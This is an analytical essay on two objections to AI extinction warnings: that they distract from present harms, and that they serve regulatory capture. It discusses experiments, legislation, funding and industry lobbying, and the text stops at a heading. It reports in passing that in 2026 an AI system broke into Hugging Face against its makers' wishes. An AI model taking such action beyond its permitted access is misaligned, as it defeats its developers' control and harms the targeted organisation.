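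In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers in a headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They wrote that narratives about existential risk "are not constructive" (quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's reply, *Big bang, low bar*). They argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for more powerful AI, which benefits AI companies, and lets a small group of executives and technologists crowd other people out of the debate. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar plea in May after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. In October, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

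Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who wrote with Gebru), made this objection in an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, *The big leap in artificial intelligence will come when it is inserted* (2024). She named disinformation, deepfakes and biased facial recognition as present harms, and said that putting all the focus on extinction took attention away from what matters now. When asked whether society was adequately addressing present threats, she answered "Yes", though she noted that regulation was difficult. If that was her considered view, she thought the distraction had not yet done much damage.

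Some people in industry also made this objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, both did so around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They had a commercial reason to prefer another subject, since rules meant to prevent extinction fall mainly on developers of large models. That motive doesn't make them wrong, but it fits badly with the suspicion that the whole industry wants to talk about extinction.

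The objection came back after the alarm of September 2026, with a different list of harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and "AI war machines". The L.A. Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) named environmental damage from data centres and lost jobs.

### Older versions

The objection is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one humanities scholar said that the books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Far more critics began to use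 the objection in 2023, but they did not invent it then to replace arguments that had failed.

Pinker gave a broader version in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* in February 2018. He made three complaints about talk of doom in general:

- False alarms can be catastrophic themselves. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003.
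- People have a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety. A list that puts exotic dangers beside real ones dilutes the urgency of the real ones.
- People who think humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it.

Pinker listed climate change and nuclear war as the real dangers, so his budget argument concerns how people divide their worry among all the world's problems. Gebru's argument concerns how they divide it among the problems of AI.

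For fatalism he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the grim outlook meant looking after themselves and their loved ones. The two attitudes go together, but the survey doesn't show that warnings cause either of them, since gloomy people may simply agree with gloomy statements. Some indirect support comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Avoiding the subject is closer to disengagement than to despair. It also weakens the claim that talk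 of extinction distracts from present harms, because a subject that people avoid is unlikely to take up much of their attention.

Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replied that the point about finite resources begs the question, because whether to spend them on AI risk depends on whether the risk is serious. He also doubted that the few people then working on the problem could be taking much from anything else, though this reply was stronger in 2018 than it is now.

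### From talk to neglect

Swoboda and colleagues collected the popular statements of the objection and turned them into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of extinction from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; technology executives come to dominate the debate on policy while arguing for self-regulation; AI companies frame the public discussion around future risks; and political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.
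2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of extinction distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Premise 1 as written requires all four effects, but a defender of the argument needs only one, provided that it leads to neglect of present harms.

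Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT explains both the investment and the surge in warnings, so the two could have risen together without either causing the other. Swoboda and colleagues add that many warnings concern the misuse of fairly ordinary systems to make biological weapons, which does little to advertise AI as all-powerful, and that new money could also pay for work on present harms. A defender of the objection could drop the claim about attention and argue that extra investment puts products into use faster than regulators can examine them. That would make present harms worse even if they received as much attention as before, but the defender would still have to show that the warnings brought in some of the money.

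Executives are prominent in the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction made them so. Executives in tobacco and energy had just as much influence while playing their products' risks down, which suggests that money and power explain it. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement, and a larger danger should strengthen the case for regulation. The complaint by *Nature*'s editors about exclusion survives much of this. The subject of a hearing affects who counts as an expert on it. If legislators ask about future models, the obvious witnesses are the people who build them, whereas someone who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm has more to say about present systems. Anyone could check this by counting the witnesses at hearings on each subject. (Whether executives use the warnings to get rules that suit them is a separate objection.)

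Swoboda and colleagues use two examples to answer the objection about how companies frame the debate. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people in February 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's staff agreements kept them from alerting regulators to safety risks, which looks more like a company discouraging talk of any harm than one promoting talk of extinction. Neither example is decisive. Google was fixing an embarrassment visible to its customers, and most of the people on the DAIR Institute's list are not customers. A company can also keep its staff quiet while its chief executive speaks freely about the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies' framing could distract somewhat if it were abstract, concerned only systems that don't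 exist, and played down current harms.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that political leaders use existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems. Swoboda and colleagues reply by citing laws and policies from 2023 and 2024 that dealt with present harms. These are evidence against the claim that politicians ignored present harms, but not against the weaker claim that they would have done more about them without the talk of existential risk.

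Premise 2 has the same difficulty. Suppose that without any talk of extinction, legislators would spend 100 hours on AI, all of them on present harms. If the talk adds *G* hours to AI and extinction takes up *E* hours, present harms get 100 + *G* − *E* hours, so they lose time only if *E* is greater than *G*. If the talk adds 50 hours and extinction takes up 40, present harms gain 10. If it adds 20 and extinction takes up 40, they lose 20. Critics who say that attention is finite have given a reason to expect *E* to be above zero, but they have to show that *E* exceeds *G*. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and his co-authors, comes closest to explaining why it might, by arguing that people take cues from one another about what to attend to and so crowd onto one subject.

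How much is lost also depends on whether the same work can reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. Richards and his co-authors think it often can, because an unreliable program connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being clever. On the other side of the dispute, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The DAIR Institute's demand that companies disclose how they build their models would suit most people who warn of extinction. Some work would help with only one of the two. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which on some accounts of extinction risk would do nothing to reduce it. They accept that there may be "some" distraction, but say no one has shown it to be significant.

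### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this objection experimentally. In 2024 they ran three online surveys with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

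Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the change in the average rating after people read the extinction headlines. The adjusted *P* is roughly the probability of seeing a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

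| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
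| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines drew concern away from present harms, the last seven changes should be negative. Six are positive, though only the one from February is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in May, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question of more people in June and found no fall. The range calculated from their unadjusted *P*-value for June runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall looks unlikely. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

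The paper's title rejects the distraction claim more firmly than its text does. The text reports no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A commentator on the side of those warning about AI risk went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

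The experiment cannot support that. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. The rating scale also didn't make participants choose between dangers, because they could rate every one highly. The first two surveys also asked people to rank dangers, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi judge the hypothesis on the ratings.

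Above all, the experiments measured the concern of ordinary people, whereas Buolamwini was talking about money and legislation, and Pinker about how the whole world sets its priorities. Voters can worry about bias as much as ever while a parliamentary committee spends its time on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can lead people to overlook documented harms.

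### Legislators' time and research money

The strongest evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions comes from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling those issues. Swoboda and colleagues accept this explanation, arguing that a climate summit likewise spends little time on local air pollution. The British government's later changes to its AI Safety Institute, created around the time of the summit, are harder to dismiss. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias. Still, the government cited crime and national security as its reasons, not extinction, and the renamed institute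 took on some present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

Foundations kept funding work on present harms after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year. Its funding for the DAIR Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, and foundations may plan their grants long before a change in public mood affects them. ChatGPT had also increased interest in questions about AI, so the grants might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

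Law gives a somewhat better test. If the objection is right, rules on present harms should have stalled where extinction was under discussion. In 2023 it was under discussion at the White House and in the European Parliament, where, as Price recounts, the president of the European Commission raised it in a speech. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs as well as the safety of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order, including the parts on bias and powerful models, in January 2025 because he saw it as an obstacle to innovation.

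The European Union's AI Act began as a draft law in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of it concerned present uses of AI. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful, but they kept the older parts. The Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A defender of the objection can still point to the timetable. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, while in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for systems such as hiring tools by more than a year. That is a setback for people concerned with present harms, but the reasons the Commission gave, late technical standards and businesses' need for relief, have nothing to do with extinction.

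In California, people warning of catastrophic risks had less success than critics focused on present harms. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several AI bills on issues such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could hold back innovation and that, by concentrating on the largest models, it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. His second reason resembles the distraction objection, which in this case helped defeat a bill on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Within about two weeks he signed another on companion chatbots, with protections for users who talk about suicide.

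In these cases, reluctance to regulate business was the main obstacle to rules on present harms, and it also held back rules on extreme risks. But most of this evidence comes from before the alarm of September 2026, when, according to the L.A. Times commentary, politicians were rushing to propose limits on AI research. If *E* ever exceeded *G*, it would most likely be in months like those. Someone could check this in the records of legislative committees by comparing the hours they spent on each subject with the bills they left waiting.

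### Why better AI does not refute the objection

Some critics said in 2015 that human-level machines were centuries away, a claim that progress in AI could undermine. The distraction objection instead concerns how people and institutions divide their attention. It could be true even if AI never improved again or if superintelligence were a year away, so no AI test score counts against it. Evidence about committees, budgets and newspapers could.

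Whether the distraction matters depends partly on the size of the danger. Moving an hour of work from present harms to extinction does harm only if the suffering that hour would have prevented is greater than the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by the loss extinction would cause. Better AI may increase how much an hour of work reduces that probability, since there may be more risk to remove and real systems to study. It may also increase the present suffering an hour could prevent, because a more capable system can replace more workers, fake more convincing videos and watch more people. We therefore can't tell from progress alone whether the objection has become stronger or weaker, and critics can keep making it without checking whether it is true.

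In practice, few critics make this objection without also judging how large the danger is. Mitchell called human extinction by AI very unlikely and said that a superintelligent system would care about our values. The DAIR Institute's reply calls powerful digital minds "imaginary", and the L.A. Times commentary says that AI is not about to wipe out humanity. These are views about steps one to four, and evidence can count against them. A critic who relied on them in 2023 would need to re-examine them in 2026, even if everything the critic said about attention still held.

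The line between present and hypothetical harms has become less clear. When the DAIR Institute wrote its reply in March 2023, an AI system breaking into a company against its makers' wishes was hypothetical. After July 2026 it was a present harm with a known victim, Hugging Face. A legislator who spends an hour on that break-in is working on present and hypothetical harms at the same time.

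## The objection that warnings serve regulatory capture

Critics who complain of regulatory capture expect the largest AI companies to shape the rules legislators write to prevent extinction, and to profit from them. This objection does not depend on whether the danger is real, because a law can address a real danger and still keep competitors out of the market.

### Trucks, bootleggers and Baptists

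The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The phrase is nevertheless now closely associated with him.

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not admitted any new major carrier since 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

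He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so trucks competed less with the railways) and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks damage bad roads, so the rules had a public purpose, but they also followed the railways' interests.

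Stigler qualified his theory in two ways that matter for AI. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they govern, though he thought these exceptional. He also noted that politics often favours small firms. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%.

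Stigler's account leaves open why voters put up with such rules. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. He explained this by comparison with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists make the moral case for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because they profit when their competitors close for a day.

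The regulatory capture objection does not require anyone to conspire or lie. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that firms may share the campaigners' worries, but that the resulting rules still tend to cost small firms and newcomers disproportionately.

### The charge against the AI companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that an agency should license powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Microsoft's president soon compared such licences to a driving test. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI licensing in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI may kill everyone, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups could not enter. A month later he said on a podcast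 that big companies wanted a business in which nobody could operate without fleets of lawyers (Fortune, 2023).

His argument has four steps:

1. The leading companies warn that AI could be catastrophic.
2. The warnings lead governments to adopt rules such as licences, tests and reporting duties.
3. The rules cost startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and alter, more in proportion to their size than they cost the leading companies.
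4. So the warnings entrench the leading companies at the public's expense.

Many people who use the argument add that this is *why* the companies give the warnings, but the first four steps do not depend on that claim.

Step 3 depends on compliance having a fixed cost. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost *F* = $10 million a year whatever the size of the firm. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, and a startup with $20 million pays 50%. The large company is better off under the rule if its extra profit *G* from having fewer rivals is greater than *F*. There is decent evidence that this can happen. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites quickly cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used, and the market for those suppliers became more concentrated.

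Andreessen's own example is weaker. He points out that the American banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 grew much larger after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress had presented as the solution. But several of those banks had acquired failing rivals during the crisis, before the Act passed, so their size alone can't show what the Act did.

In October 2023, according to Business Insider, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that the largest technology firms were promoting the "bad idea" that AI could cause human extinction because they wanted strict rules that would keep out competitors. He was still making the argument in New Delhi three years later. In a post of 29 October 2023 that DailyAI reproduces, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying massively and attempting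 "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

LeCun's main concern was open-source AI. If regulators made it impossible, he argued, a few companies on the American west coast and in China would control everything people read and see. Regulation could plausibly end open release, because a developer cannot recall a published model, so a legal duty to be able to shut it down could amount to a ban on publishing. But people who sincerely fear that copies of a dangerous system will survive would also oppose publication, so we could not tell from a rule against open release whether its supporters feared the danger or wanted to shut out competitors.

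The best evidence of a commercial motive comes from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, called open-sourcing AI unwise on safety grounds, but he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023). Altman had told legislators that he did not want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects, though they would still need to "comply with things".

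In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked him, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei rebutted the accusation in a public statement. Reid Hoffman, who opposes slowing technology down, took Anthropic's side (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

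### Too many rules or too few

Other critics think the companies want to avoid regulation instead. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of extinction helps them do so. He begins with tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI companies have a new tactic. They point to enormous future dangers, which make present ones look small and make the companies seem the only people able to handle them.

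Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events as evidence. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed discrimination and similar harms among the risks of AI, but never the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules companies had agreed to in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

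A sequence like this can't show that the warnings caused the retreat. The Act ended up with more duties than the draft, which is odd if the warnings were a plan to escape the law. Kayser-Bril also emphasizes that executives who signed the March 2023 pause letter kept building AI. The criticism fits Elon Musk, who started an AI company that year, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the letter.

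Both complaints count as regulatory capture in the academic sense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a law can be captured because it is too weak as well as because it shuts out competitors. Most people arguing about AI use the term only for laws that shut out competitors, a usage Wei and colleagues consider too narrow.

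The two complaints nevertheless contradict each other as accounts of what the warnings are for. A company can't be using the same warnings, over the same bill, both to obtain strict rules and to escape them. They also lead to different expectations:

- If the warnings are meant to build a moat, as Ng, LeCun and Sacks believe, the leading companies should support binding rules, above all licences. They should resist exemptions for small firms, since an exemption lets the competition in.
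- If the warnings are meant as an escape, as Kayser-Bril believes, the leading companies should fight binding rules and offer voluntary promises, and they should be content for rules on present harms to shrink.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy in January and February 2024, none of them then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules. Some described companies trying to soften the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising the amount of computing power at which the heavier duties began. Both changes would free more developers from the rules rather than create a barrier to competitors. These are the opinions of a small sample, given before most of the American bills existed. Most interviewees also thought American AI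 policy had not yet been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues.

### What the companies backed and what they fought

The public record since then is a better test than anybody's suspicions.

| Measure | What leading companies did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency, proposed in 2023 | Altman proposed it and Microsoft supported licences | Congress did not create one |
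| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after changes; Musk supported it | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Newsom signed it |
| California's AI safety bills, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported them | Newsom signed them in September |
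| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it | Voluntary, with no legal force |

The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against the view that the companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Startups couldn't afford to train such models, so the burden would have fallen almost entirely on the companies that LeCun had accused. Two of the three, OpenAI and Google, opposed the bill, as did LeCun, Ng and Andreessen's firm. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to whom LeCun had addressed his post, supported it.

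A defender of the moat theory can reply that SB 1047 would have imposed liability without requiring a licence, and that only a licence shuts competitors out. OpenAI also said it preferred federal rules. But it had lobbied for lighter rules in Europe, which fits the escape theory much better. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act, at about the time Altman was touring the world calling for regulation.

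Anthropic is the harder case, and was a sensible target for Sacks, because it is a leading company that did ask for binding rules, as the moat theory predicts. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after winning some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It then endorsed SB 53, a narrower 2025 law on safety plans that also requires large developers to report serious incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before Sacks attacked Anthropic.

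The law Anthropic asked for does little to protect it from smaller competitors, though. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Amodei cited in his reply to Sacks. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Under the $10 million compliance cost assumed above, the startup that would have lost half its revenue pays nothing, and the smallest firm over the threshold pays 2% of its revenue. *F* still falls on Anthropic, but *G* nearly disappears. A threshold like this is more like Stigler's oil quotas, which gave small firms the better deal, than his airline board.

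Exemptions may not fully protect small firms. Startups often build on models that larger companies publish, so a rule that discouraged Meta from publishing could hurt an exempt startup. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, and audits may cost far more than $10 million. Sacks's complaint was partly about having many different state laws at once, which is a burden even if each is mild. Lobbying to remove the small-firm exemption, or to set the threshold low enough to cover smaller rivals, would be evidence that a company wants regulation to protect it from competition.

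The AI industry's election spending doesn't fit a single plan either. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want light national rules instead of state ones. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Its largest backers included Andreessen's firm, a16z, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave the money personally. a16z presents its political programme as a defence of startups against "baptists and bootleggers", but that argument counts OpenAI among the bootleggers. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In the autumn of 2026 Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report listed by the podcaster Liron Shapira.

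By then the companies were asking for more regulation than they had in 2024. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published within five weeks of one another that summer. All three wanted outside testing of the most powerful models before release, and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. Each took an existing institution as a model:

- Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency able to block a release from its first day.
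- Hassabis wanted something like the body that polices American stockbrokers, paid for by the industry and overseen by the government, with reviews that would begin as voluntary.
- Altman wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a forum led by the United States that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

Axios adds the worry that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification, while startups and open-source developers do not. All three plans give somebody power over entry to the frontier, which is the power Stigler expected industries to seek. Hassabis's plan is the most exposed to his criticism because the firms would fund their own supervisor. Amodei's is less exposed. In American aviation, the board that limited competition was separate from the agency that certifies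 aircraft, and Congress abolished the board and kept the agency. The agency had its own trouble with capture, in the form of lax oversight. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The accord Washington delivered on 29 September covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Robert Wright said on Shapira's podcast that the companies were basically promising to police themselves. This is close to what Kayser-Bril would expect, except that the companies had publicly asked for more. Altman and Amodei had called for a body with real powers, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier. The Trump administration had resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", as Axios put it, because it wanted to stay ahead of China.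 That resistance is enough to explain the weak accord without extinction talk, though the companies may have been relieved by the outcome.

OpenAI's change of position between SB 1047 and the bills of 2026 has several possible explanations. The company may have become large enough to benefit from regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face may have convinced its leaders that rules were necessary, or only that rules were coming and it was wiser to help write them. OpenAI's support for a bill doesn't show which explanation is right. But the industry was not following a single strategy, since the companies disagreed with each other over SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI asked for strict rules in one place while resisting them in another.

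Ng and LeCun have a stronger case now than they had in 2023. The warnings had produced hardly any binding rules by then, so step 2 of the argument was a prediction. Since 2025, states have passed laws, some with the support of leading companies, and there have been open proposals for a frontier AI gatekeeper. Step 3 still lacks evidence, because the laws that passed with the companies' support have not been shown to cost their small rivals much.

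### Interested speakers and disinterested ones

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) summarised Sacks's accusation as the claim that talk of AI safety is merely one company's commercial tactic. Albergotti called this claim convenient for people who want AI to go faster. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither bears on whether AI is dangerous.

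As with the charge of hype, a speaker's interest matters only when listeners have to take the speaker's word, for instance about models that outsiders can't inspect. If Amodei points to the Hugging Face break-in, his motives are irrelevant, because anyone can examine the event. An argument has premises that a listener can check, whoever states them. Andreessen accepted this in principle. He wrote that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and then offered reasons, chiefly that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything. (A few paragraphs later he was questioning the Baptists' motives again.)

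Andreessen's own interest is at least as large. His firm invests in AI startups, and the literary scholar Alan Jacobs complained, in notes on the essay, that Andreessen never asks whether he would get richer if people believed him. Meta, LeCun's employer, was publishing its Llama models and had a commercial reason to want open release to stay unrestricted. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* argues that LeCun was eminent enough to work anywhere and may have shaped Meta's strategy, so his views were probably sincere. That defence is reasonable, and it applies equally to Amodei. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that suit the accuser, citing both Andreessen and LeCun.

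Having an interest in the outcome gives us reason to put less weight on a person's word, but it doesn't make their claim false. Amodei claims that frontier AI needs binding rules, and Andreessen claims that it doesn't. Both have an interest in the answer, so we should put less weight on the word of each, but their claims can't both be false because they contradict each other.

That makes people with less at stake more valuable as witnesses. Hinton, Bengio and Russell would gain little from a cartel, and they supported SB 1047 when most of the companies did not. Even LeCun, in his post, accused them only of "giving ammunition" to people seeking capture, which makes them Baptists in Yandle's sense. Andreessen went further and counted anyone with a salary or grant for studying AI risk as a probable bootlegger. A researcher paid to study a danger has a reason to think it important, and some groups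 that warn of extinction would lose their donors if the danger went away. But this is an interest in funding, not in keeping out startups, and it can't explain warnings from a tenured professor who could study something else.

Disinterested people can still be mistaken, and their sincerity doesn't prevent a law from being badly designed. Yandle applied his own theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), where he wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic" but that Altman was still a potential bootlegger. He worried that companies, officials and campaigners would settle into permanent cooperation, in which rivals learned one another's plans and new products never appeared. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility has reason to worry about that too, since a regulator that depends on the companies for its knowledge and money may be slow to stop them. Wei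 and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. People who warn of catastrophe could support all of these measures without lowering their estimate of the risk.

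## How to tell updating from a moving target

A critic who once said that human-level machines were impossible may now say that warnings about them help OpenAI keep competitors out. These claims could both be true. The change looks suspicious because both claims lead to the conclusion that nobody should act on the warnings, and because the second became popular at about the time the first stopped being convincing. It can be hard for others to tell whether the critic has learned something or only found a new excuse.

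### What the two terms mean

Updating means changing how strongly one believes something because of evidence, in the direction the evidence points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for this, also gives the amount. If *V* is a person's view and *E* is the new evidence, then

odds on *V* after *E* = odds on *V* before × P(*E* if *V* is true) / P(*E* if *V* is false)

Suppose that in 2016 a critic is 90% sure that human-level machines are at least fifty years away, which is odds of 9 to 1. She thinks that if she is right, there is a 5% chance that by 2026 a program will finish software jobs that take people a whole day, and if she is wrong, a 50% chance. If such programs then appear, her odds should fall to 9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.9, which takes her confidence from 90% to about 47%. If it drops only to 85%, she has updated far too little.

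A moving target is a conclusion that someone keeps fixed while replacing the reasons for it as each one fails. Four things have to be true:

1. The person gave a reason for the conclusion.
2. Evidence has since refuted that reason or badly weakened it.
3. The person is as confident in the conclusion as before.
4. The person now gives a different reason, but has learned nothing new that makes it any stronger than it was.

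Honest people also drop bad reasons, so doing so doesn't prove that a critic is moving the target. Someone who loses one reason but finds good evidence for another may rightly remain as confident as before, and someone who loses the weakest of five reasons should become only slightly less confident.

### A worked example

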